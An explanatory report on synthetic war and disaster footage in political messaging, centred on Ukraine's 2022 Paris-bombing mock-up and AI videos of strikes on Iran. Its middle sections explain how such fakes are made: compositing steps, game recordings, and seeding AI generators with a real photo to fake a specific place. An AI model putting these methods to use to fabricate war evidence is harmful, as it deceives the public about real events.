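# Synthetic war and disaster footage in political messaging

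## What is synthetic war footage, and how do governments use it?

In March 2022 the official accounts of Ukraine's parliament and Defence Ministry posted a video of Paris under air attack, with explosions hitting landmarks near the Eiffel Tower. On 30 August 2026 US President Donald Trump posted videos of explosions engulfing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal.

Neither attack happened. A filmmaker says he made the first video, and its explosions are special effects, according to *The deepfakes in the disinformation war* (2022), a fact-check by the German broadcaster DW. Reuters reporters Hafezi and Lawder (2026) wrote the next day, in *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire*, that the second video was AI-generated and that no such attack had taken place. Officials in several countries have published similar videos during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East,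 for purposes ranging from pleading for help to threatening an enemy.

### Terms

Synthetic footage is video of events that no camera recorded. Its makers may use visual-effects software, a game engine (the program that draws the world of a video game) or generative AI, which can produce a clip from a written description. Real film of a street also counts as synthetic if an artist adds computer-generated explosions to it.

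The definition doesn't specify a tool because outsiders often can't tell which one the maker used. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 articles that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about false or misleading material that might have involved AI. In 33 articles the fact-checkers stated outright that AI was involved, and in 13 they called it almost certain, or close to that. In the other 66 they used weaker words or gave no estimate, and a person with editing software may have made some of that material.

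Synthetic footage is a mock-up when its makers present the event it shows as imagined, and fabricated evidence when someone presents it as a recording of something that happened. The same video can be used as either.

Fabricated evidence can accompany a real event. On 23 June 2025, Iran launched missiles at a US military base in Qatar. Social media users then shared a night-time clip of explosions over a city with a caption announcing the attack. The caption was accurate, but Full Fact pointed out in *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* that the clip carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Such cases are awkward for fact-checkers, who have to reject the footage while confirming the event.

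Researchers also sort falsehoods by what the sender knows. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a usage in which disinformation is false or misleading material that its creators and spreaders know to be false, and misinformation is such material spread by people who don't know this. Fabricated evidence can be either. A broadcaster that airs a clip of a fake explosion, believing it is real, is spreading misinformation even if whoever made the clip meant to deceive.

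Old or mislabelled real video often circulates alongside synthetic footage. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, accounts on X passed off a video of an Iranian missile attack on Israel as new, but Zoe Weyand of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact established that it dated from October 2024. Fact-checkers can settle such cases by finding the video's true place and date, which synthetic footage does not have. In its coverage of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, PolitiFact noted that misrepresented media had historically been more common than AI imagery during breaking news, though accounts on both sides of that war were also sharing AI imagery.

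The other is the deepfake of a person, a video that changes a real person's face or voice so that they appear to say something they never said. In March 2022, one deepfake appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender, and another appeared to show Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announcing a peace deal. DW found that the maker of the Putin video had apparently altered the sound and mouth movements in a genuine address from 21 February.

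Synthetic war footage is harder to rebut than a deepfake of a real person. Zelenskyy rebutted the deepfake of himself on his official accounts, whereas nobody has the same standing to rebut a video of a burning city. The authorities there can deny it, but people expect each side in a war to deny its losses, so their denial is less convincing.

### Four messages

An official who posts synthetic footage can mean one of four things by it.

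A warning shows viewers an attack that could happen to them. The Paris video is the standard example. Text near the end prompts viewers to imagine the same thing happening in another European capital, and the video closes with a plea for a no-fly zone over Ukraine or for fighter aircraft. The sender of a warning would not be the attacker, and wants something from its audience, which is usually a friendly or neutral public.

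In a threat, the sender shows viewers what it will do to them. The Associated Press' *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* (2026) treated the Kharg post as a threat to Iran and described the footage as a stylized, imaginary attack. Threats and warnings can work even when nobody mistakes the video for a recording, because a threat depends on what the sender is able to do and a warning on what viewers already fear.

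A sender who presents synthetic footage as evidence is claiming that the events shown happened. Of the four messages, only this one fails once viewers learn how the video was made, so the sender has a reason to hide its origin.

The last message is a boast that the government is strong and, often, that its enemy is ridiculous. The clearest examples come from the White House, which two weeks into the 2026 war was publishing videos that cut real missile strikes together with video games and films. The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* describes one that mixed "Top Gun", "Iron Man" and "Braveheart" with shots of Iranian targets blowing up, and ended with a voice from the game "Mortal Kombat" declaring a flawless victory. Another used SpongeBob. These videos are a borderline case of synthetic war footage, since the strikes were real and nobody would mistake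 a cartoon for combat film. This report includes them because they put real destruction and invented images side by side in one official feed.

Scholars disagree about what boasting of this kind achieves. Roger Stahl of the University of Georgia, who has written two books on how governments present war, told Axios in *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* that playing up military power has historically succeeded in suppressing criticism at home. Samuel Woolley, a disinformation scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, told Axios that the posts were unwise on security and electoral grounds, and that they desensitize both the people who post them and the people who watch. Both scholars were giving their judgement and cited no measurements.

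### How a clip changes its meaning

Footage of an explosion doesn't show whether the event could happen, will happen or has happened. The sender has to make that clear through the text of the post, a title on the video or the identity of the account. Most of this context is easy to lose. Downloading a clip and uploading it again separates it from the original post, and trimming the last few seconds removes a closing title. PolitiFact noted that users can crop out a generator's visible watermark.

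After the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, an AI-generated TikTok video was reposted on Facebook with added text presenting it as the American attack. The video showed smoke and fire in the distance, as if filmed from an apartment balcony. AAP FactCheck's *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation* reported that the original poster had clearly labelled it as AI-generated. The added text turned the same footage into fabricated evidence, and the original poster had no part in the change.

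A caption can also stay attached to a video and still leave its meaning unclear. Several hours after the Kharg post, with Trump's words still attached, Reuters reporters Stewart and Lawder (2026) wrote in *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* that it was unclear whether he was making a threat or an attack was under way. Only weeks earlier, in July, the same account had posted videos of real explosions in Iran. If a sender neither labels a video as imagined nor plainly claims that it is a recording, the video falls between the definitions of a mock-up and fabricated evidence given above, and the sender can later say he meant whichever suits him.

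People also mistake real images for fakes. In March 2026, PolitiFact found posts that wrongly dismissed images of the war as AI-made. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is possible because people know that fakes are common.

### Who sends it

The weight of a video, and the question of who answers for it, depend a good deal on the sender.

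Official accounts belong to institutions such as a parliament, a ministry or the White House, and their posts are, on their face, statements by the state. Posts by individual officials are harder to classify. Oleksandr Merezhko, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of Ukraine's parliament, shared the Paris video with his own comment. Trump posts on Truth Social in his own voice. Vice President JD Vance said after the Kharg post that the president does not announce military action on social media, but the Associated Press observed that he announces virtually all of it there. The Kharg post was odd enough that Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) checked the video and also confirmed that the post was on Trump's official account.

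State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or closely directs. Because they present their material as journalism, an audience that would discount a ministry's video may accept the same footage in a news bulletin. Covert networks instead run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts, often through false accounts, to shape opinion while concealing who is behind them. Their clips look like ordinary people's posts, so viewers have no reason to ask about a state's motives.

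Officials also borrow clips from private creators. The Ukrainian filmmaker Olias Barco told French media that he made the Paris video on his own initiative, with a producer, to shock the West, and he had posted it on Facebook before the parliament did. DW could not independently verify his account. If it is right, the Ukrainian state published a mock-up it had not commissioned. A government that borrows a clip gets footage without paying to make it and can point to somebody else if the reaction is bad. Borrowing also makes responsibility hard to trace, since a clip may pass from a hobbyist to an anonymous account and then to a broadcaster before any minister sees it.

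### The wars, 2022 to 2026

Most of the well-documented cases come from three conflicts. The first is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. The Paris video dates from the following weeks, when Zelenskyy repeatedly urged the European Union and NATO to "close the sky", meaning to impose a no-fly zone against Russian aircraft.

The second was the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran, from 13 to 24 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear facilities, and Iran struck back. The United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Iran responded with the missile attack on the base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June and, after some early violations, held for eight months.

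The third war began in 2026 and has not ended. The main dates come from *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, and *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) by ABC News. The two sources differ by a day on some dates.

- 28 February: the United States and Israel launched joint strikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region.
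- 13 March: Trump announced that US forces had bombed military targets on Kharg Island. The island that exploded in the August videos had therefore come under real attack five months earlier.
- 21 March: Trump threatened Iran's energy infrastructure unless Tehran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that normally carries about a fifth of the world's crude oil. He then postponed the attacks twice.
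- 8 April: a two-week ceasefire began, and later in the month the United States extended it indefinitely on its own initiative. A US naval blockade of Iran followed within days of the truce.
- 17 June: the two governments signed a memorandum that formalized the ceasefire, ended the blockade and opened 60 days of talks.
- 8 July: after Iranian attacks on merchant ships and a new round of US strikes, Trump declared the ceasefire over. Hafezi and Lawder count two weeks of American bombing that month.
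- 17 August: the 60 days ran out without a final agreement.
- 30 August: US forces struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island, and Iran fired missiles at two US air bases in Jordan. It was the first direct exchange in about a month, and Trump posted the Kharg videos within hours of it.

The fighting has continued since then at a lower level than in the spring. In early December 2026, talks remained stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was again blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. In Yemen, the Iran-backed Houthi rebels were fighting Saudi-backed forces and had repeatedly attacked Saudi military, oil and transport sites.

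## How is the footage made?

Someone who wants film of an attack that never happened can add effects to real footage, record a video game, or have an AI model generate the clip. Effects and game recordings were already common in 2022. AI video became realistic enough to compete with them only around 2025.

### Adding effects to real film

Compositing means combining pictures from several sources so that they look like one shot. The explosions in the Paris video of March 2022 are special effects, which an artist could add by compositing.

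1. The artist films the place, or finds existing film of it.
2. Software tracks the camera. It follows fixed points, such as window corners and road markings, from frame to frame. When a camera moves, near points shift more than distant ones, so the software can calculate where the camera was and which way it pointed at each moment. A virtual camera then copies that movement, and an added explosion stays attached to its building however much the operator's hand shook.
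3. The artist adds smoke, fire or aircraft. Fire can come from film of a real blast shot against a black background, or from a simulation that calculates how hot gas rises and spreads. Aircraft are usually 3D models.
4. The artist outlines whatever stands in front of the blast, such as a lamp post or a passer-by, so that it covers the smoke.
5. The artist matches the light. A fireball should brighten the walls around it, and the added parts need the same blur and grain as the film.
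6. Sound goes on last. Sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so the bang of a distant explosion has to arrive after the flash.

The great advantage of compositing is that it shows a real place, which local people will recognize. The work is laborious because each step takes practice. If the motion tracking is poor, the smoke slides against the skyline, and if the explosion casts no light on nearby walls, it looks pasted on. If the explosion comes from stock footage, a fact-checker can also find it in other videos.

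General-purpose AI models have begun to take over some of this work. The Chinese business publication 深眸财经 (2026), in *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and Unreal Engine, two programs for building 3D scenes. Given one open-ended instruction, it made a YouTube video about itself, handling everything from research and script to voice-over and editing. Such a video is much easier to make than believable footage of an air raid on a real street.

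### Recording a video game

Military games and simulators can already show tanks, jets, missiles and explosions in motion from any angle. In some, a player can stage a battle, choose the weather and time of day, and record the screen. Often the person who deceives viewers has simply copied a clip that somebody else made for fun or advertising.

On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putterman (2022), in *These video clips do not show Russia’s attack on Ukraine*, traced two Facebook videos to video game footage. One, supposedly a live broadcast of a jet dodging heavy gunfire, came from Arma 3. The other included a barrage of missiles from a teaser for War Thunder that had been online since at least December 2021.

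A game contains only the places its designers built, so it can rarely show a particular street in Kyiv or Tel Aviv. Game footage therefore suits scenes where the location is barely visible, such as tracer fire in a night sky.

After the Twelve-Day War, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, wrote that game clips, recycled images and fake live streams had circulated in the wars in Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza. It judged that AI content had now taken disinformation to "an industrial level". In *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting*, Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass (2025) found that people were still passing off game footage as combat during the Twelve-Day War.

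### Generating a clip with AI

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which produce a clip by removing noise from random static. To train one, engineers take a real clip with a caption and blend it with noise. A common version of the recipe is:

blend = (1 − t) × clip + t × noise

When t is 0 the clip is unchanged, and when t is 1 it is all noise. The engineers train a neural network on blends of clip and noise at every level of t, along with the captions, to estimate the difference between the noise and the clip. After a very large number of examples, the network is good at estimating which part of a blend is noise, given the caption.

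To generate a clip, the software runs the process backwards, starting from pure static and a written description. The network estimates the difference between the static and a clip matching the description, and the software subtracts a small share of that estimate. It then repeats these steps with slightly less noise each time. Early passes set the scene's layout, and later ones fill in texture. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, ran the open model Wan2.2 with 40 passes per clip and a faster variant with four.

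The network works on all the frames together, which helps keep a burning car looking the same throughout the clip. The same description gives a different result when the starting static is different, so users often generate several versions and keep the best.

The network reproduces what destruction usually looks like on film. No step in the process calculates how a wall breaks, and the result can combine details that don't belong together. In June 2025, Jewish News' *Phone-y war* described a fake in which part of a plane's side was missing but its windows were still lined up and undamaged.

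A written description alone tends to produce a generic city. To show a particular place, the user can supply a photograph as the first frame. The network then generates later frames that fit the photograph, keeping the street, skyline and weather while adding an explosion. Liang and colleagues studied this method because it resembles a likely form of misuse. They gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of crises and other public events, along with a written description of the clip. In one example, a rocket launch, the generated clip kept much of the original layout, lighting and camera style, but the rocket moved differently.

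Starting from a photograph also makes a clip harder for fact-checkers to expose by checking its location, because the buildings in it are real. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* reported in June 2025 that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected this method in a clip of an explosion at a Tehran prison. But the clip shows the place as it looked when the photograph was taken, so an old photograph can reveal that the clip is fake.

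### What generators could do in late 2026

The leading products came from China and Google. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, launched Seedance 2.5 in July 2026. Kling, the video business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, released Kling 4.0 in October, and Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November. OpenAI had closed Sora, whose watermark appeared on the fake clip of the attack on the Qatar base, but seemed about to revive it, according to 深眸财经.

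Clips have become long enough for almost any scene of an attack. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) put the standard length at 15 to 30 seconds and called built-in sound a baseline expectation. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds at a time, with sound, and users can extend a clip to several minutes. Kling 4.0 also reaches 30 seconds, or two minutes with extensions (杨, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线*, 2026). Google's model stops at 15 seconds. Resolution is no longer much of an obstacle either. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* lists outputs from 360p to 4K for the previous version, and most people watch war clips on a phone.

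Consistency has improved because users can supply more material for the model to follow. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips at once. Kling 4.0 accepts up to ten keyframes, which are still images that must appear at chosen points in the clip.

These are the companies' own descriptions. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison from November 2026, lists users' complaints about characters whose faces change from one shot to the next, Chinese shop signs that turn to gibberish, and fights in which the blows have no force.

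Liang and colleagues measured realism by showing silent clips to 20 reviewers, who didn't know which were real. The reviewers correctly identified generated clips 60.3 per cent of the time, but the rate was only 40.7 per cent for Seedance 2.0 and 45.1 per cent for Kling's third version. The makers of both have since released newer models. Reviewers also mistook real video for generated video in 22.8 per cent of judgements, so some of their correct answers about generated clips probably reflect general suspicion.

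The price of generating AI video has fallen to very little. Google charged about $0.10 per second of 720p video for the version before Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30 per cent price cut for the new version. AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) reported the new rate as $0.07 per second, so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. The Chinese model Vidu Q4 Preview started in October at 0.09 yuan per second, between one and two US cents. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) noted that free users could try part of the new model through two other Google products.

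The price per second doesn't include failed attempts. DoNews spent about 100 yuan (roughly $14) on a few test videos and counted retries as part of the cost of a usable clip.

Figures for time are harder to find. Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that work which once needed professional video production now takes minutes (Copeland, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge*, March 2026). Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told CBS News that a generated clip of a reporter outside the Tehran prison did nothing that older technology couldn't do, but that AI made the work cheaper and faster and allowed it on a larger scale.

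The table compares the methods for a clip of about 15 seconds. The times and costs for compositing and game footage are rough estimates because they depend heavily on how ambitious the scene is.

| | Compositing | Game footage | AI generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One artist or a small team | One | One |
| Skills | Tracking, 3D and effects work, sound | Playing the game and recording the screen | Describing a scene and picking the best result |
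| Time | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours | Minutes, plus retries |
| Cost | Mostly the artists' labour | The price of the game | About $1 at Google's November 2026 rate, plus retries |
| Typical errors | Smoke that slides, light that doesn't match | Simple fire and smoke, stiff figures, no recognizable place | Garbled signs, changing details, implausible damage |

### Why it so often looks like phone video

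In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and their co-authors at the research group AI Forensics call this style "synthetic citizen journalism", which they define as AI content that simulates an event such as an explosion or natural disaster and copies the look of a witness's smartphone footage.

The study covered the top search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Its only example of this style is a clip of a nuclear-like explosion, so it does not show how common the style is. The clip began on a YouTube channel devoted to AI-generated blasts, which had disclosed that the clip was synthetic. Other users shared it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran. More than 80 per cent of the AI content in the search results was photorealistic.

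The style works partly because it hides the errors in the table. Low resolution blurs the lettering on signs and the texture of rubble. Camera shake makes it seem natural for objects to smear or jump, and it stops viewers from following one window or piece of debris long enough to notice that it changes shape. A clip of a few seconds gives the scene less time to drift. A single take avoids cuts, where users complain that characters change most obviously.

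The style of security-camera footage can also hide some of the same flaws. The camera is fixed and often far from the action, the picture may be black and white, and viewers don't expect sound. The Tehran prison clip had this look.

Viewers expect a witness to an air raid to film it badly, and polished footage would make them ask who had a film crew ready. A short, chaotic, poorly framed clip therefore looks more authentic, and is also easier to fake.

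Generators can now produce this roughness directly. Farid told CBS News in June 2025 that a year earlier people could make a single fairly realistic image, but now they could make full video of explosions that looked like handheld phone footage. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) also describes models that reproduce the look of particular periods, including grainy mobile-phone photographs of the late 2000s, and warns that authoritarian governments could use such pictures to rewrite their own history.

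### What the companies block

Companies that sell video generators generally forbid customers to use the clips to deceive people. The rule is hard to enforce when a clip is generated, because the company sees the request but not how the customer will use the clip. A director making a film and a propagandist making a news bulletin may ask for the same footage of a burning street.

Liang and colleagues submitted the same 1,830 scenes to five commercial generators and found that their filters behaved differently. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 refused 306, about one in six. HappyHorse refused 43, Kling 40 and Runway 25, while Hailuo, from the Chinese company MiniMax, refused none.

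The scenes ranged from wars and disasters to concerts and rocket launches, so these counts are not refusal rates for war footage. The requests were also worded neutrally, so the test does not show how the filters treat openly deceptive requests. Even so, a scene that one company blocked was often available from another.

eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reported that Google puts an invisible watermark in every Omni video, and that at launch it held back tools for altering speech and other audio while it tested them.

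None of these controls bind someone who runs an open-weights model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines. The four open models in the study by Liang and colleagues returned a clip for all 1,830 scenes. Reviewers recognized their output 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent for the commercial generators. That gap may be closing. An open-weights model was among the top three in the November 2026 ranking that gen-ai.news described, which is based on blind comparisons by human viewers.

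## Why did Ukraine's parliament post a video of Paris being bombed?

Two French filmmakers made the Paris video in the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine's parliament posted it a week after NATO refused to keep Russian aircraft out of Ukrainian airspace. Judging by the captions officials added, they hoped Europeans who pictured bombs falling on their own capitals would want their governments to reconsider.

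### The post and its audience

The parliament's Twitter account posted the video late on 11 March 2022, though some fact-checkers date the post to 12 March, probably because of time zones. In the caption, the parliament asked whether the Eiffel Tower or Berlin's Brandenburg Gate would still be standing under endless Russian bombing, and whether readers thought this didn't concern them. It continued, "Today it's #Ukraine, tomorrow it will be the whole of #Europe."

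Other official accounts followed within a day. The culture and information ministry posted the video on Facebook and Telegram and called Ukraine "a shield for the whole of Europe", according to *Information Policy Ministry releases video*, by the state news agency Ukrinform. The Defence Ministry posted it on 12 March, tagging NATO and telling it to close the sky. Merezhko, the head of the parliament's foreign affairs committee, added, "We also thought that it could never happen."

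The parliament's post passed 2.2 million views, according to a report by the fact-checking service VERIFY on the website of the US television station 9News. Newshub's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry releases CGI mock military attack on Paris* (2022) gave an early count of 552,000 for the Defence Ministry's copy. The London Economic put the copy shared by the Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper, above two million. Together, the three copies had at least 4.7 million views, though some people must have watched more than once.

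### The film, shot by shot

The film lasts 45 seconds. Reporters' descriptions differ a little on the order of the middle shots.

1. A woman poses for a photograph, holding her hands so that the Eiffel Tower seems to stand between them. Two large explosions go off behind her. She ducks and runs, and the camera shakes.
2. Bombs hit other parts of the city. Smoke rises around landmarks, among them the Sacré-Coeur basilica.
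3. People inside a flat watch the attack while sirens sound and a baby cries.
4. Fighter jets fly over the Seine, and a plane drops a bomb. Flames and smoke surround the Eiffel Tower. People scream, and someone swears in French.
5. White text appears: "Just think if this were to happen in another European capital." The word "another" makes Kyiv a European capital too.
6. The film ends with words credited to Zelenskyy. He promises that Ukraine will fight to the end and asks the West to close the sky or "give us air fighters". The last line is "If we fall, you fall."

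That last line shortens something Zelenskyy had told anti-war rallies across Europe by video a week earlier, as DW reported in *Ukraine's Zelenskyy condemns NATO over no-fly zone decision* (2022). The text doesn't state that the attack is staged, so viewers have to work that out from the words "just think if".

Barco, the director, told the French newspaper Le Monde that he wanted Paris's monuments in the foreground, filmed in the style of social media stories. The Connexion's *War in Ukraine* reported the interview in English. His choice of style explains the amateur framing of the first shot, and it mattered a great deal once other people began cutting the film.

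### Who made it

Olias Barco is a French screenwriter, director and producer who was living in Kyiv, although DW described him as Ukrainian. His producer, Jean-Charles Lévy, is also French, and the two had worked in Ukraine for about four years. When Barco spoke to Le Monde, he had taken his wife and children out of the country and was in western Ukraine. He said he had made the film "out of rage", because the people he lived and worked with were dying while nobody acted.

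According to *Shocking video of bomb blast in Paris leaked online*, a rough translation of the Le Monde report, a large French effects company helped make the video. Barco wouldn't name the company or his other collaborators, because he had already received threats. He had first meant to stay anonymous, but came forward once his name appeared in rumours.

Both men say that the Ukrainian government neither ordered the film nor paid for it. Ukraine's digital ministry gave Forbes a similar account, quoted in Black Dot Research's *Was the Eiffel Tower bombed during the recent protests in France?* The ministry said that "some Ukrainian creative guys" had made the video to help the war effort, and that the government didn't mind reposting such work. Everyone who gave these accounts had an interest in the answer, but none of the fact-checks cites evidence that the government commissioned the film.

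Accounts differ slightly on how the film reached the parliament. Lévy told VERIFY that the makers had sent it directly to people they knew in Ukraine, hoping they would spread it, instead of posting it themselves. But DW found that Barco had posted it on Facebook before the parliament shared it. Either way, the makers wanted Ukrainians to circulate the film, so its appearance on official accounts was close to what they had planned.

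Many news reports and fact-checks nevertheless called it a government production. Lecca (2022) wrote in *Et si les Russes bombardaient Paris?* that the parliament had staged the bombing. In *If We Fall, You Will Too*, Heo attributed the film to the Defence Ministry and called it a deepfake. "War on Fakes", a Russian Telegram group, claimed that the Ukrainian authorities had created it deliberately.

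In 2023, *Amid Unrest In France, CGI Video of Jets Bombing Paris Viral* (Gandhi, 2023) and *Outdated Doctored Video Alleged to Feature Bombed Eiffel Tower* (Abo Marq, 2023) repeated the mistake of naming the Ukrainian government as the video's maker. Abo Marq's employer, the fact-checking site Misbar, had already published the correct attribution in *The Video of Paris Under Russian Attack Is Fake* (Boufous, 2022), which credited Barco and Lévy two days after the parliament's post.

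The error is understandable, since neither the parliament's caption nor the Defence Ministry's credited anyone. Ukraine's institutions chose to publish the video that way and are responsible for that.

### The argument

By 11 March, Western viewers had seen two weeks of real footage from Ukrainian cities that most of them had never visited. Barco and Lévy used the same sirens, screams and shaking camera in their video, but set it in a city that almost everyone recognizes.

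Zelenskyy was using the same device in speeches. On 15 March he asked Canadian lawmakers to imagine waking to explosions at four in the morning and hearing of missile strikes on Ottawa's airport, according to the transcript of his *Speech by President of Ukraine Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Parliament of Canada* (2022). He also asked them to picture Russian bombs hitting Toronto's CN Tower, then to close the airspace over Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zelensky appeals for help from Canada in emotional speech* (2022).

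Asking people to imagine an attack on their own city can be a way to appeal to their sympathy, by arguing that they should help those under attack because they would want help themselves. It can also be a way to predict that the attacker will reach them next unless somebody stops him. The film's text mostly appeals to sympathy until its last line, while the parliament's caption makes the prediction explicitly.

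In 2014, Save the Children had relied on sympathy alone in a film about a girl in London. It shows about a second of each day in her life over a year, as war breaks out in Britain and her family has to flee. The charity wanted concern and donations for Syria's children, and sympathy was enough for that. It did not suggest that Syria's war would spread to London. Barco and Lévy wanted Western governments to risk a war with a nuclear power. Sympathy was a thin justification for that, and Ukraine's officials needed Europeans to believe that they were in danger themselves.

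A staged film can't provide evidence that Russia would go beyond Ukraine. DW noted that Ukrainians who defended the film online often cited a Russian television discussion in which Oleg Matveychev, a member of Russia's parliament, said there was no way to stop halfway. The presenter went further and asked who had said that Russia must stop at Ukraine's borders. The exchange shows that people could air the idea on Russian state television, but it is weak evidence of what the Kremlin intended.

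### What Ukraine was asking for

Four days before the parliament's post, the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group published *No-Fly Zone in Ukraine* (2022), which set out what enforcing a no-fly zone would require.

To enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, NATO aircraft would have had to be ready to shoot down any Russian plane that entered it. To protect its pilots, NATO would probably have had to destroy Russian radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Some of those missiles have a long range, so some targets might have been inside Russia. NATO would have had to keep this up for as long as the war lasted. The United States and its allies had enforced no-fly zones over Iraq, Bosnia and Libya, but never against an opponent with modern air defences and forces nearly as strong as their own.

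NATO's foreign ministers rejected a no-fly zone on 4 March. Jens Stoltenberg, then the alliance's secretary-general, said he understood Ukraine's desperation but that a no-fly zone could lead to a full-scale war in Europe involving many more countries. Zelenskyy answered that NATO had given Russia "the green light for further bombing". According to Business Insider's *Ukraine's Ministry of Defense posted a video of the Eiffel Tower* (2022), Putin then warned he would regard any step towards a no-fly zone as taking part in the war.

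Ukraine's officials warned that a wider war in Europe would follow if NATO did not impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, while NATO's ministers warned that imposing one would cause such a war. The video made a wider war easier to imagine but did not help viewers judge which side was right about its cause.

The film also made a no-fly zone look like a simpler remedy than it was. It shows attacks by jets, which such a zone is designed to stop. Crisis Group pointed out that Russia had not yet made full use of its air force and was relying more on artillery, rockets and missiles. Barco himself spoke of a sky "full of missiles". NATO patrols could not have stopped artillery shells, and it was unclear how far removing Russia's aircraft would have changed the war.

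NATO never imposed the no-fly zone. A year later, Poland and Slovakia sent Ukraine fighter jets, which met part of the film's alternative request.

### The criticism and the makers' reply

Many people who replied to the posts were angry. One French user told the parliament that it had put itself on the aggressor's level and said they now distrusted the images in the news. An English-language reply sarcastically thanked the Kyiv Post and added, "Now I'm suspicious about any footage I see from the war". Others were moved. Heo quotes a commenter who found the video violent but took it as a sign of how desperate Ukrainians must be. A handful of replies can't show what most viewers thought.

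The distrust was a real risk for Ukraine, which needed foreigners to believe its authentic footage. On 4 March Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, dismissed accusations about an attack on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant as part of a campaign of "lies and disinformation". A week later, several Ukrainian state accounts posted a realistic video of an attack that never happened. Posts in Serbian soon cited it as an example of false information from Ukrainian officials, according to a fact-check by the news agency AFP, republished by the Indian site BOOM. Nobody has shown that the film led people to doubt a particular real attack, but it gave Ukraine's opponents a genuine example to use.

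*A war of information* (Putterman, 2022) listed the video among misleading content that Ukrainian government accounts had shared. The list also included doctored photographs of road signs and the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fighter pilot whose supposed feats nobody had verified. Scott Radnitz of the University of Washington told Putterman that it was fair to criticize Ukraine for sharing some misinformation, but that Russia's propaganda was far worse. The Paris video fits poorly in that list because the parliament's caption and the film's closing text both framed the bombing as something to imagine, whereas officials had presented the pilot's story as true.

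Barco replied that he had made "a film about a possible future, not a propaganda film". Lévy said that they had not meant to create propaganda or spread false information. They can reasonably reject the charge of deception, because the complete film, seen with the parliament's caption, is a mock-up. Their denial of propaganda is harder to accept, because they made the film to win support for a military intervention, it ends with a president's demands, and a defence ministry published it. Most people would call that propaganda whether or not it fooled anyone.

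The makers meant well, but they also had no control over copies of the video. Within days, Forbes published an article in which experts warned that spreading it might be dangerous, according to the Indian news site The Quint. Their warning soon proved correct.

### The versions without an ending

By 16 March, five days after the parliament's post, a TikTok user had uploaded a shortened version with "Eiffel Tower bombarded" written across it in Indonesian. Posts like it claimed that Russia had attacked Paris in retaliation for Western sanctions. In the caption, the TikTok user asked whether Indonesia wanted to join in imposing sanctions on Russia. Barco and Lévy had meant to frighten people into helping Ukraine, but their film was now being used to scare people out of opposing Russia. AFP counted only about 18,000 views across the posts it found.

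Many more people saw the film in the summer of 2023. On 27 June a police officer shot dead Nahel M., a 17-year-old, at a traffic stop near Paris, and riots spread across France. Within days, people were posting the film as footage of the riots.

- On 2 July an account that claimed to be a news outlet in Delhi posted the clip. Black Dot Research found that it had more than 313,000 views. The account carried a blue tick, which by then anyone could buy.
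- Kulsum (2023), in *Fictional video depicting an aerial attack on Paris shared as real*, traced a 29-second version. One post, captioned "Can you believe it? #Paris is dying", had over 669,000 views, and another had more than 600,000.
- An 18-second version circulated with a Thai caption about France crumbling. Facebook posts carrying it passed 1.7 million views, according to AFP's *Fictional Paris bombing video falsely linked to 2023 France riots*. That is about three-quarters of the count for the parliament's original post.

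These numbers don't show how many people were taken in. Some viewers will have seen the absurdity at once, since rioters don't have fighter jets. Others came across the footage among real pictures of burning cars and looted shops, along with old clips and film-set stunts that users had also relabelled as the riots.

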